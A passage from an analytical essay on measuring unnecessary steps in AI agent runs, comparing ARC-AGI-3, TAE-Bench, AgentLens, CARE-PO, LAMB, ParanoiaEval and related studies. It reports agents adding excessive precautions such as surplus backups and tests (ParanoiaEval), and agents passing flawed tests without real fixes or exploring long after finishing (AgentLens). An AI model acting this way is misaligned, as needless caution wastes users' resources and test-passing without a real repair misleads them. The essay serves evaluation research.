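In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model in two harnesses. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condensed long histories.

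Memory evidently has a large effect on scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a large gain for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same two features. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none. That is 34 points more than it scored in the standard harness at maximum effort. Constantin also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because Sol's score came from the standard harness.

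An agent that loses its earlier reasoning may have to repeat experiments to recover what it had learned. In the invoice task, an agent might open folder A again because its harness had discarded the record of the first visit. The second visit would be reasonable given the information the model had, but the user could still consider it avoidable, since changing the harness would prevent it. Action counts measure the combined performance of the model and the harness.

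Newer models have raised both scores. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives results for three recent models, shown here with the two earlier ones:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
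| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Each level has a maximum score, so the scores do not fully show how far an agent's action count falls below the human baseline. If the baseline is 100 actions, an agent that takes 93 gets the same maximum score as one that takes 20. The raw counts show that GPT-6 Astra, in the adapter at maximum effort, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected models to keep needing more actions than people even after they learned to solve the games.

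### A human count is a norm, not a minimum

Astra's results show that the human baseline can't be treated as the shortest adequate trajectory. With the baseline as L\* in Roitman's formula, Astra's efficiency would have been above 1 on nearly every level. A human step count reflects what certain people did under certain conditions, and several of those conditions have little to do with whether a step was necessary.

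The participants in the ARC-AGI-3 study had a reason to finish quickly but no reason to save actions. They received a fixed fee plus $5 for each game they solved, and they had 90 minutes for a series of games. For a person, pressing a key to see what happens is often faster than working it out. An agent scored only on its number of actions has the opposite incentive, because it can think for as long as it likes without lowering its score. Some of Astra's advantage may therefore come from thinking more before each action.

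Tools make this difference larger. In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra run its own code, and Astra wrote separate programs to solve mazes, handle combat and predict the movements of patrols. An agent with such programs can simulate many moves and submit only the ones that work. The human participants had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad, and ARC Prize cautions that the conditions were not comparable. The halved action counts come from the adapter, without these tools.

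The baseline also leaves out everyone who gave up. In the public data, people completed the whole game in only 145 of 342 attempts (42%) at the 25 public games. Every game counts as solvable by people because at least two participants finished it. But the median on a hard level includes only the players who completed that level, and they were probably better at the game than the typical participant.

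Human step counts also depend on habits and interfaces. The OSWorld-Human annotators used keyboard shortcuts but mostly avoided scripts, so an agent that edits a spreadsheet with one command could take fewer steps than they did without making better decisions. An agent that can only click might be unable to match the step count of a route that relies on a shortcut.

A similar step count also does not show that an agent and a person reasoned in a similar way. Two players can each finish a level in 20 actions after forming quite different ideas of how it works. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) accepts comparisons with people as useful evidence about behaviour but argues that human-like efficiency should not define good reasoning.

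### Why first-time players make a better reference

Still, a good argument for human counts is that a first-time player faces much the same uncertainty as the agent and must take actions to find out the same things. A first-time player's count therefore approximates the foresight standard without requiring the evaluator to write down a prior or compute the best policy.

*ARC-AGI-3* tracks three action counts for each level. The *optimal playthrough* is an estimate of the fewest actions needed by someone who fully understood the game, which corresponds to the hindsight minimum. The *best first-run playthrough* is the lowest count among first-time players, and the *human baseline* is the upper median. The ARC Prize Foundation treats the gap between the first two as the number of extra actions needed to explore and learn the rules. This probably underestimates the number a first-time player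 usually needs, because the best of about ten first attempts is likely to include some lucky guesses.

The invoice task works the same way. Suppose five people who have never seen the office all open the folders in alphabetical order. If they take no avoidable steps, their median is seven steps, which equals the foresight reference for the agent's search order. Under the ARC-AGI-3 formula, the agent's nine-step run would score (7/9)², or 60%, compared with 31% if the baseline were the hindsight minimum of five.

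But the approximation fails easily. An agent that starts with D and then opens A, B and C takes eight steps and scores 77%, although its search order was as good as the five people's. If three of them also reopened the ledger to check the entry, the median would rise to eight. An agent could then make the same check without penalty, even if it made mistakes too rarely for the check to be worthwhile.

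First-time players and agents may also differ in what they can see and what they already know. ARC Prize gave both the same instructions and list of available actions, and designed the games to avoid words, cultural symbols and resemblance to existing games. But people see a coloured picture, while a language model may receive the same frame as a grid of integers. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that this difference is not what limits models, because Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game when researchers gave it a specially designed harness. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* disagrees, as its subtitle states: "Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3". If that is right, agents take some of their extra actions to work out what is on the screen, and the human baseline includes few such actions.

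The defence does not apply to OSWorld-Human, because its annotators had the forum answers. An agent that opens two wrong menus before it finds the right setting will exceed their step count even if nothing on the screen showed where the setting was. To measure how much of the excess comes from such searching, an evaluator could give the same tasks to people who have never used the program and compare their step counts with the annotators'.

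## References built from many successful solutions

A human step count does not show which of the agent's steps were unnecessary. Matching the agent's steps against one recorded solution doesn't work well either, because most tasks have several good solutions. Liu and colleagues give the example of finding the total on a photographed receipt. An agent can look at the picture, run text-recognition software on it, or write a script. If the reference uses a script, an evaluator who compares the solutions step by step will treat looking at the picture as a mistake. A reference may also contain intermediate results that another solution doesn't need, such as subtotals for each department when all the expenses can be added at once.

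Two projects from 2026 build a reference for each task by pooling several successful solutions. TAE-Bench pools the facts that people established while solving the task, and AgentLens pools the steps that other agents took.

### Evidence graphs in TAE-Bench

TAE-Bench, which Liu and colleagues released in November 2026, has 191 tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, images, audio and code. All models work in the same harness with the same 27 tools. For each task, the researchers build an *evidence graph*:

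1. Three experts each complete the whole task without seeing the others' work.
2. The team collects the facts and intermediate results from the three solutions and traces each one to its source.
3. It merges duplicates, splits compound claims, and works backwards from the required output to add anything missing.
4. Each remaining claim becomes a node, with a program that checks whether a tool's output or the state of a file establishes it.
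5. Links between nodes record which claims support which.

The graphs have 11,846 nodes, or about 62 per task. In one expense audit, a node for a receipt and a node for the company's rule on alcohol both support a third node, which classifies the claim as alcohol. Either the right text or a view of the original photograph satisfies the receipt node, so the graph does not require a particular tool.

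A program then goes through the agent's run and gives every call except the final submission one of four labels:

- *Error*: the call failed.
- *Repeat*: an earlier successful call used the same tool with the same arguments.
- *Effective*: the call satisfies a node that no earlier call satisfied, or an effective call used what it produced.
- *Redundant*: the call succeeded but fits none of the other labels.

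Credit can pass back through several calls. If an agent writes a script, runs it and opens the resulting file, and the file contains a new fact from the graph, all three calls are effective. A call that writes a script the agent never runs gets no credit.

The *effective interaction rate* of a run is

effective calls / all calls except the submission

and a model's rate is the average over its successful runs.

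The nine-step invoice run has eight calls besides the submission. Suppose the graph has nodes for the invoice's location, its amount, the open ledger and the saved entry. Opening folder C, reading the invoice, opening the ledger and writing the amount each satisfy one node, so the rate is 4/8. The first visits to A and B are redundant, and the second visit to A is a repeat. Reopening the ledger also counts as a repeat, even though the ledger has changed since it was first opened, because the rule compares only the tool and its arguments. In the tiger problem, the same rule would count every listen after the first as a repeat.

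Graphs can also include negative findings. If this graph had nodes for "the invoice is not in A" and "the invoice is not in B", the first visits to those folders would earn credit and the rate would rise to 6/8. The designers' choice of nodes therefore determines whether the score follows the hindsight standard or something closer to the foresight standard.

### Routine and strategy tasks

The first section mentioned a task that GPT-6.1 Sol solved in 3 calls and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 15. In each run, two calls produced the credited evidence, so the rates of effective calls were 67% and 13%. The rates differ only because Sol made one uncredited call and DeepSeek made 13.

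Liu and colleagues tested 27 models. Of the 191 tasks, 148 are routine, such as applying a reimbursement policy to receipts. The other 43 are strategy tasks, in which the agent has to work out something that nobody has stated, such as which holiday calendar explains the hours in a spreadsheet. Six of the models did as follows:

| Model | Routine tasks solved | Effective rate, routine | Strategy tasks solved | Effective rate, strategy |
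|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.2% | 81.8% | 65.1% | 52.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.2% | 79.9% | 51.2% | 60.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.8% | 75.6% | 60.5% | 46.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 83.8% | 66.1% | 39.5% | 54.9% |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 90.5% | 50.7% | 65.1% | 33.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.1% | 37.1% | 41.9% | 22.3% |

Sol has a higher rate than Astra on strategy tasks but solves fewer of them. Since the rate covers only successful runs, Sol may look better partly because it failed the tasks that need the most exploration.

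All 27 models have lower rates on strategy tasks, possibly because agents waste more calls when nobody has told them what to do. Another possible reason is that solving these tasks involves testing ideas that turn out to be wrong, and a graph built from three people's solutions may have no nodes for those ideas.

A geometry task shows how hard it is to tell wasted calls from useful exploration. Kimi-K3.1-Pro built three candidate shapes, projected each onto the given picture, and measured how far the points were from where they should be. The typical errors were 2.0, 13.1 and 12.8 pixels, so it chose the first shape, which was right. Only 8 of its 35 calls earned credit. Some of the other 27 were probably wasted, but comparing the right shape with two wrong ones was a sensible way to solve the problem. Liu and colleagues warn that their graphs may fail to credit useful exploration.

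Comparing two models gives better evidence that many uncredited calls are avoidable. On the 102 tasks that MiMo-V2.6-Pro and the smaller MiMo-V2.6-Flash both solved, Pro made 4.6 fewer calls per task. Calls classified as redundant, which earn no credit, accounted for 3.8 of that difference, while the two models made almost the same number of effective calls (15.2 and 14.8). Flash might still have needed some of its extra calls, since a weaker model may have to look up or test what a stronger one can infer.

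### A high rate does not mean a short run

The effective interaction rate does not compare a run's length with a reference. Two runs in which every call earns credit both score 100%, even if one is three times as long as the other. Liu and colleagues say that a full score does not necessarily mean a run used the fewest calls.

The rate can fall when an agent becomes more efficient. Suppose an agent reads 32 receipts one at a time and makes six uncredited calls. Each reading satisfies a new node, so its rate is 32/38, or 84%. If it reads eight receipts at a time instead, it makes four effective calls. With the same six uncredited calls, its rate is 4/10, or 40%, although the run is about a quarter as long. A similar effect may explain why Kimi-K3.1-Pro made fewer calls than its predecessor Kimi-K3 on the 127 tasks both solved (27.0 against 29.7) but had a slightly lower rate.

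Pooling also makes the score lenient towards an agent that does the same job twice. If one expert calculated subtotals and another added everything at once, the graph can contain nodes for both methods. An agent that uses both earns credit for both, although either would have been enough.

The labels could also be wrong. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues describe how to compare them with human judgments. Two reviewers read complete runs without seeing the automatic labels and decide which calls contributed to the task. The labelling program is acceptable if it withholds credit from no more than 10% of the calls they consider useful. The appendix sets no limit on credit given wrongly and reports no results from such a comparison. At the 10% limit, a run in which 80% of the calls were useful would score 72% if the program made no other mistakes. Differences of a few points between models that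 work in different ways could therefore come from the labelling.

### The receipt audit

How an evaluator counts steps can matter as much as which steps earn credit. The first section compared two models on an audit of 32 receipts. Four models completed it correctly:

| Model | Calls | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 14 | 12 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 50 | 9 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 73 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 85 | 58 |

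A *round* is one turn of the model, in which it can issue several calls before it sees any results. Sol combined the receipts into four sheets, so it had less to look at. Terra ran text recognition on each receipt separately but issued all 32 of those calls in two rounds. Most of Terra's calls were unnecessary if the shortest adequate trajectory is the one with the fewest calls, but the 32 separate readings added almost nothing to the trajectory's length if it is measured in rounds.

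The same pattern appears across the 151 tasks that Astra, Terra and Sol all solved. Terra made the most calls per task (18.1, against 14.7 for Astra and 14.4 for Sol) in the fewest rounds (9.7, against 15.8 for Astra and 13.6 for Sol).

Rounds are a better unit than calls for an evaluator who cares about tokens. Across the 27 models, the number of rounds typically explained 94% of the variation in token use between tasks, while the number of calls explained 79%. This is consistent with the model rereading the record once per round, however many calls it then makes. Batching explains only part of the differences in round counts. DeepSeek issued its text-recognition calls four at a time, and issuing them sixteen at a time would have reduced its total from 58 rounds to 52, still far more than the others.

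### AgentLens: pooling what agents did

*AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) builds its references from agents' successful runs instead of people's solutions. The runs come from OpenHands, a programming agent, working on SWE-bench Verified with eight models ranging from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models have since overtaken all eight. Forty-seven tasks had enough successful runs to build a reference. Those tasks have 1,815 runs, of which 1,136 passed.

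The method has three stages:

1. A program labels each step by its purpose: exploration, implementation, verification, or orchestration (planning and bookkeeping). The label depends on what came before. Reading a file counts as exploration, but reading it again after editing it counts as verification.
2. The program merges up to five passing runs of the same task into a *prefix tree*. Runs share a path for as long as they take equivalent steps, and the tree branches where they diverge. Two readings of the same file are equivalent if they overlap by at least 30%, for example.
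3. It compares another run with the tree and gives it a score from 0 to 100. A run is never part of the tree used to score it.

The score combines four measures:

| Measure | Weight |
|---|---|
| Alignment: how well the run's steps match those in the tree, partly taking order into account | 20% |
| Coverage: what share of the steps in the tree the run includes | 15% |
| Coherence: whether the agent moves forward from exploring to editing to testing, with penalties for going back and for blind retries | 30% |
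| Timing: whether it does each kind of work at the same stage of the run as the reference runs do | 35% |

The researchers chose the weights that best separated passing runs from failing ones in a pilot set of 278 runs. The score therefore measures how closely a run resembles successful runs, not how economical it is.

Sahoo and colleagues sort successful runs into tiers using a version of the score that also awards points for passing. They call a run *ideal* if it scores at least 70, *solid* from 47 to 70, and *lucky* below 47. Of the 1,136 successful runs, 229 (20.2%) were ideal, 785 (69.1%) were solid and 122 (10.7%) were lucky.

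In 42 of the lucky runs, the agent kept trying until something worked. In 41, it made an incomplete fix that the tests failed to catch. Another 19 were very short and included no testing, and in five the agent explored far too much.

One of those five is a clear case of waste. GPT-4.1 took 100 steps on a one-line fix. Its tests passed at step 43, but it kept exploring for 57 more steps, ending with five identical directory listings. The agent already had evidence that the fix worked, so most of those steps would count as unnecessary even under the foresight standard.

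The remaining 15 lucky runs used valid approaches that the tree did not contain. Excluding them lowers the lucky share from 10.7% to 9.4%. So pooling reduces the problem of a single reference but does not remove it. Because the score also gives weight to coherence and timing, many other unusual solutions still scored well. These made up about 53% of the successful runs and were orderly but had little in common with the tree.

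### The best-rated runs contain more waste

A separate part of AgentLens checks for five kinds of waste: regression loops, where the agent returns to an earlier stage of the work; blind retries, where it repeats similar actions without diagnosing the failure; redundant steps; unnecessary exploration, where it explores files that no reference run needed; and cyclic patterns. It ignores any pattern that also occurs in the tree.

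One would expect lucky runs to contain more waste than ideal ones. They contain less. Redundant steps occur in 57.2% of ideal runs and 24.6% of lucky ones, and the other four kinds are also more common in ideal runs. The last two columns below multiply each share by the average number of steps wasted in the runs affected:

| Kind of waste | Ideal runs affected | Lucky runs affected | Wasted steps per ideal run | Wasted steps per lucky run |
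|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression loops | 47.6% | 18.0% | 8.9 | 1.3 |
| Blind retries | 44.5% | 39.3% | 1.2 | 4.5 |
| Redundant steps | 57.2% | 24.6% | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Unnecessary exploration | 6.6% | 0.8% | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Cyclic patterns | 41.5% | 15.6% | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Total | | | 13.5 | 7.4 |

AgentLens counts almost twice as many wasted steps in an ideal run as in a lucky one. Blind retries are the only type of waste that takes up more steps in lucky runs than in ideal ones.

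Part of the gap comes from the definitions. The 19 short, untested runs belong to their category partly because they contain no waste. Without them, about 29% of lucky runs contain redundant steps, which is still only half the rate for ideal runs.

Length may explain more, since a longer run has more chances to repeat something. Sahoo and colleagues similarly use length to explain why redundant steps are slightly more common in passing runs than in failing ones. Lucky runs average about 21 steps, so about 35% of their steps are waste. Ideal runs would have to average more than 38 steps to have a lower share of waste. The paper does not give the average length of ideal runs, so this explanation is untested.

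AgentLens may also be counting careful work as waste. An agent that edits a file, runs the tests, sees one fail and goes back to the code has returned to an earlier stage, but a good programmer would do the same. An agent that never runs the tests cannot learn that it needs to go back, and in 57 of the 122 lucky runs the agent did no verification. Excluding blind retries, regression loops account for about four fifths of the difference in wasted steps between the average ideal run and the average lucky one.

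But verification is not always labeled as waste. Of the 15 lucky runs with valid but unusual approaches, 13 included some verification, and 11 had no waste. Seven engineers and language models checked a sample of the purpose labels, and the program agreed with their consensus 94% of the time. Sahoo and colleagues report no such check of the waste labels and do not define exactly what makes a step redundant. Someone would have to read a sample of the flagged steps to learn how many were really unnecessary.

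A simpler part of the explanation is that the scoring formula doesn't directly penalize redundant steps, and an agent that does more can cover more of the tree. An agent that does very little will miss most of the tree, even if it fixes the bug.

### Five runs on one bug

Five successful runs on a bug in Requests, a Python library, show how far this can reverse the ranking. The last column divides the length of the shortest of the five runs by the length of each run, as in the 2008 planning competition:

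| Model | Steps | AgentLens score | Tier | Shortest run ÷ steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 33 | Lucky | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 6 | 32 | Lucky | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 11 | 88 | Ideal | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28 | 67 | Solid | 0.14 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34 | 22 | Lucky | 0.12 |

GPT-4o found the faulty line, changed it, added a test, ran the relevant tests and reviewed its changes. Opus 4.6 made a targeted edit and stopped after four steps. If the task is only to make the hidden tests pass, at least seven of GPT-4o's steps were unnecessary. If the user also wants a tested repair, Opus 4.6's run was inadequate and does not belong in the comparison.

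The other two lucky runs raise a worse problem, because the tests may pass on unrepaired code. According to Sahoo and colleagues, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a script to reproduce the bug but did not edit the library's source code, and GPT-4.1 made no edits at all. Both runs passed. If those descriptions are right, the shortest adequate trajectory has zero steps, as on the impossible airline tasks in τ-bench. A pool of successful runs is unreliable if the test that selects them is flawed. This task alone produced 16 of the 122 lucky runs.

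### Who is in the pool

Any passing run, including a lucky one, can become part of a tree. Because AgentLens ignores patterns that occur in the tree, a wasteful reference run makes the same waste acceptable in other runs. The choice of reference runs noticeably affects the scores. Sahoo and colleagues originally found a lucky share of 10.7%, but the share was 8.3% when they rebuilt the trees from randomly chosen passing runs and 9.2% when they excluded lucky runs from the trees.

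An agent also scores higher when the reference trees include runs by the same model. Excluding all those runs lowered the average scores of seven of the eight models, by as much as 3.8 points. The models' ranking changed little, but an evaluator who builds a reference mostly from one model's runs will tend to favour the way that model works.

### An upper limit on the minimum

An evaluator could measure agents against the shortest solution in either project's pool, though neither project does this. If that solution really meets the success condition, its length is an upper limit on the true minimum. New solutions can lower this limit but not raise it. In the terms used for planning, the pool supplies *u*, the length of the best known plan, but not *b*, the number of steps that every plan must have.

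In the earlier example, three people walking from room 1 to room 5 might all go through rooms 2, 3 and 4. The shortest solution in the pool would then take four moves, even though the route through room 6 takes two. Room 3 would also look unavoidable, because everyone passed through it.

Additional solutions help most when they come from solvers that approach tasks differently. In TAE-Bench, models from the same company chose more similar mixes of tools than models from different companies did, even on tasks that both models solved. Ten runs from one company's models may therefore all miss the door to room 6, which a single run from a different kind of solver might find.

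## Labels given by people and language models

Pooling solutions requires several good runs of every task. Showing one finished trajectory to a person, or to a *judge model* (a language model that labels or scores another agent's work), and asking which steps were needed takes much less work. This method works for any task that leaves a readable record. But the labels depend on how the evaluator words the question and how much of the run the labeller can see, and few studies have checked their labels against anything else.

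### Calls that a judge would delete or merge

*CARE-PO* begins by diagnosing redundant calls in 221 trajectories on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that agents answer with web searches, page visits and short programs. The agents were two Qwen3.5 models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters. A separate model, Qwen3.8-27B, examined each call in turn and labelled it redundant if the agent could have left it out or merged it into a neighbouring call.

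The judge found at least one removable call in 183 trajectories (82.8%), and those trajectories had 5.7 removable calls on average. It labeled 68.0% of all calls as removable. Removable calls appeared in 85.7% of the smaller model's trajectories and 80.2% of the larger model's.

*CARE-PO* groups the waste into three forms:

| Form of waste | Trajectories with it, out of 183 | Share of those with a wrong answer |
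|---|---|---|
| Calls that add no task-relevant information | 166 | 42.2% |
| Repeated calls | 116 | 68.1% |
| Evidence gaps | 76 | 73.7% |

The first form covers off-topic searches, further checks of a fact the agent has already confirmed, and several calls where one better call would have been enough. An evidence gap occurs when the agent does not follow up a useful clue and searches elsewhere. In one run of 20 calls, a link to a World Bank table with the relevant figures appeared in the results of six calls. The agent never opened it and ran out of calls without answering.

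Although the rows overlap, their counts show that repetition is closely associated with failure. The second row implies 79 wrong answers among the trajectories with repeated calls, an error rate of 68%. The first row implies 70 wrong answers and excludes only 17 of the 183 trajectories, so there were at most 87 wrong answers in total. At most 8 of these were therefore among the 67 trajectories that had some waste but no repeated calls, an error rate of 12% or less. Repetition may only be a symptom of a run that has already gone wrong, but it can also do harm by using up the remaining calls.

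At least 79 of the 183 trajectories failed, and in those "removable" can mean only that the call contributed nothing to the evidence behind the answer. Merging also makes the count hard to interpret. If one search could have replaced two neighbouring ones, each can be merged into the other, so a judge that labels calls one at a time may mark both, although merging would remove only one.

In a second round, the judge saw the question, the correct answer and the whole trajectory, and wrote a one-line reason for each label. It classed 61.0% of the untrained 9B model's calls as removable. For comparison, a simple rule flagged any call that used the same tool as an earlier one, with nearly the same arguments and result. The rule flagged 1,307 of 7,964 calls, and the judge had marked 99.8% of those as removable.

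That is reassuring about the easiest cases. But the untrained model alone made about 2,500 calls that the judge labeled removable, and the rule leaves well over a thousand of them unconfirmed. The unconfirmed calls include the fruitless searches and extra checks that people would be most likely to disagree about. *CARE-PO* reports no comparison with human labels.

The "necessary" labels also need careful interpretation. After training, the 9B model made 59% fewer calls in its low-effort setting with almost the same success rate, and calls that the judge labels necessary accounted for about a fifth of the reduction. The labels may still be correct, because a call can be essential to one route and unnecessary in another.

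### Judging a step by what the agent knew

Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LAMB*, use a definition much closer to the foresight standard. LAMB is a memory system that stores an agent's beliefs as numbers instead of written notes, and the researchers treat redundant actions as a sign of what an agent has forgotten. An action is redundant if it

1. reveals no new information,
2. causes no change that matters to the task, and
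3. satisfies no precondition for a later step.

The labeller may use only information that was available before the action. Looking in an unexplored place is therefore not redundant just because a more direct route turns out to have existed. Ding and colleagues divide redundant actions into five categories:

| Category | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Re-observation | Gathers facts it has already observed |
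| Unnecessary search | Keeps exploring after it knows where the target is |
| Unnecessary manipulation | Changes something irrelevant, or undoes progress |
| Failed retry | Tries again without addressing the cause of the failure |
| Repeated operation | Produces an effect that already holds |

Trying a locked door again without the key is a failed retry, but trying it again after fetching the key is not redundant. In the invoice run, the only clearly redundant step is the second visit to folder A. Reopening the ledger probably doesn't count as redundant under the definition, because Ding and colleagues accept that an agent often needs to look again after changing something. That makes one redundant step in nine, or 11%. A judge who applied *CARE-PO*'s criterion with the whole run in view could remove four of the nine steps, or 44%: both visits to A, the visit to B and the final check.

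The definition doesn't quite fit its own categories. An agent that keeps opening drawers after finding its target learns what is in them, so its search is not redundant under the first condition unless "information" means information that the task requires. Labellers who read the condition differently would get different totals.

Ding and colleagues applied the definition to ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. They classed 16.40% of LAMB's actions as redundant, compared with 34.10% for PABU, a rival system that keeps a written summary. Failed retries made up 20.06% of PABU's actions and none of LAMB's. They suggest that written summaries tend to record that an action happened but not whether or why it failed.

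LAMB's runs were slightly longer than PABU's, however, averaging 13.9 actions against 13.2 over 200 ALFWorld tasks. If the redundancy rates apply to those runs, LAMB took about 2.3 redundant actions per task and PABU 4.5, but LAMB also took about three more actions that were not redundant. LAMB solved more of the tasks within 30 actions (92.5% against 86.5%), which may account for part of the difference.

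The paper does not state whether people or a model assigned the labels, or whether the labellers knew which system had produced each run. It also gives no figure for agreement between labellers. The 17.70-point difference is large, but it is hard to know how much of it another labeller would reproduce.

*ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the foresight standard easier to apply. It contains 200 pairs of programming tasks, and the two versions in each pair differ by a single fact. In one version, for example, the agent can find evidence that a file could be regenerated if lost, which makes a backup unnecessary. The other version removes or reverses that evidence. An answer card for each version lists the actions that are enough to complete the task and the precautions that would be excessive. A judge model, calibrated against human labels, then checks the agent's run for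 excessive precautions.

Depending on the model and harness, agents took unnecessary precautions in 11.2% to 58.7% of runs in which evidence against those precautions was available. These are shares of runs, so they cannot be compared with *CARE-PO*'s share of calls. The method also covers only defensive work, such as surplus backups and tests. But the labeller does not have to guess what the agent could have known, because the researchers made the evidence available themselves.

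### Did the call raise the chance of success?

Iskandar and Gamez (2026), in *Eta Given Delta*, ask a different question. They define the *marginal tool utility* of a call as

Δ = P(success | calls up to and including this one) − P(success | calls before it)

One could estimate both probabilities by letting the agent continue many times from each point. To save money, Iskandar and Gamez instead asked GPT-5.4 whether the difference was positive. It saw the call, its result, and the record as it stood just before and just after the call, but nothing later.

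They tested the method on 25 tasks in which an agent has to diagnose and fix faulty software. Besides its ordinary programming tools, the agent could consult system logs, developers' discussions and project tickets. The judge's verdicts on calls to those three sources were as follows:

| Source | Useful calls, GPT-5.3-Codex | Useful calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | 52 of 79 | 26 of 47 |
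| Discussions | 7 of 49 | 3 of 23 |
| Tickets | 23 of 76 | 3 of 34 |
| Total | 82 of 204 | 32 of 104 |

If the verdicts are right, removing the discussions and tickets should do little harm, while removing the logs should reduce success. With all three sources, GPT-5.3-Codex solved 8 tasks and Gemini solved 9. With logs alone, each solved 9. With none of them, GPT-5.3-Codex solved 6 and Gemini solved 5.

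The results are in the predicted direction, but 25 tasks provide only weak evidence. A score of 9 out of 25 is compatible with a true success rate from about 18% to 57%. If removing the logs made GPT-5.3-Codex fail three tasks it had solved and changed no other outcomes, all three changes would go the same way by chance one time in four, assuming each was equally likely to go either way. For Gemini's four tasks, the figure is one in eight. Iskandar and Gamez ran each set twice with consistent totals, and both models' scores changed in the same direction. This strengthens the evidence somewhat, although both runs and both models used the same tasks.

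The experiment also tests tools rather than individual calls. The judge labeled 23 of GPT-5.3-Codex's ticket calls useful, but the model solved no fewer tasks when it had no access to tickets or discussions. Those calls may have supplied facts that the agent could also find in the logs. A call can raise the chance of success when it is made, even if it isn't necessary.

Conversely, if an agent is certain to finish the invoice task from any point, no call can raise its chance of success, so by this definition every call has zero utility, including the one that opens the right folder. The measure works best on tasks that the agent may well fail.

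Removing the discussions and tickets also doubled GPT-5.3-Codex's average share of useful calls per run, from 36% to 72%. The average rose because the sources with the fewest useful calls were gone. The agent did not get better at choosing which logs to read, as the judge labeled 66% of its log calls useful before the change and 67% afterwards.

### Text that the agent no longer needs

Some studies look for redundancy in the agent's *context*, the record that the model rereads before each step. Removing old text from the context saves money, but the step that produced the text may still have been necessary.

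In *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction*, Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2026) inspected 100 programming trajectories and found three kinds of wasted text. *Useless* text was never relevant, *redundant* text appears elsewhere in the record, and *expired* text was needed earlier but no longer is. For example, when an agent opens several files to look for a bug and finds the faulty one, the contents of the others expire. Their system, AgentDiet, uses a cheaper model to shorten long entries two steps after they appear. In one case it cut the output of a test run from 1,995 tokens to 259, mostly by dropping a list of tests that had passed. The agent still had to run the tests to learn which one failed.

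Across two models and two benchmarks, AgentDiet cut the text going into the model by 39.9% to 59.7% with little change in success rates. The average number of steps barely changed in three of the four combinations and fell from 57 to 44 in the fourth. A cruder version that deleted long entries increased the average from 39.7 steps to 45.4 and lowered the success rate from 65% to 58%. Agents apparently had to take extra steps to recover the deleted information.

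Reducing the text an agent reads can increase the number of steps it takes. The TraceLite system (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) deletes the results of earlier calls as soon as the agent edits a file, and turns older results into compact images. On 400 tasks, it reduced input text by 33% and solved 313, compared with 312 for the unmodified agent, but the average run grew from 14.65 steps to 17.52.

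In a separate experiment on 100 tasks, the researchers told the agent where the relevant code was and left out the search that had found it. The agent solved 78 tasks, compared with 77 when it did its own searching. Xiao, Liu and colleagues conclude that the details of the search have little value once its result is known. That seems right, but the experiment doesn't show that the search itself was unnecessary. Telling the agent where to look is like telling the invoice agent to open folder C, so the comparison uses the hindsight standard.

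### How often labellers agree

Researchers usually measure agreement between two labellers with *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters when one label is common. If two people each called 68% of steps removable but chose them at random, they would agree on about 56% of steps (0.68² + 0.32²). If they instead agreed on 80%, kappa would be only 0.54.

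*CARE-PO*, *LAMB* and *Eta Given Delta* give no such figure for their labels. Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) come closer in *CodeTracer*. They labelled programming runs themselves, with access to the reference solution. In successful runs, they marked steps that did not contribute to the final solution or that the agent later reversed. Two people independently labelled a random 15% of the trajectories, but the reported kappa of 0.73 measures agreement on the decisive mistake in failed runs, not on redundant steps.

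How much labelers agree about an agent's mistakes varies widely between studies. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), 22 graduate students looked for the step that caused each failure. Pairs of students chose the same step 40.3% of the time and steps more than 20 apart 38.1% of the time. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports kappas from 0.78 to 0.94 for its main labels on failed runs. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people reviewed them. Starting from the same draft probably made the reviewers more likely to agree, though the two studies also used different labels and tasks.

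Judging whether a step was necessary could be easier than finding the cause of a failure, since an exact repeat is obvious, but it could also be harder, because the labeller has to imagine a run that never happened. Instructions can settle some disputes in advance. In *HANSEL* (2026), people marked the steps that a reader would need to check how a web agent reached its answer, and the instructions excluded steps from a plan that the agent later abandoned. Two labellers who follow that rule may agree perfectly about folders A and B, but this would only show that they had applied a hindsight rule consistently. The visits could still have been reasonable when the agent made them.

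A comparison with careful human labels would show how far a judge's errors distort the total. Suppose that 20% of steps are really unnecessary. If the judge catches 90% of those but also flags 30% of the necessary ones, it will report

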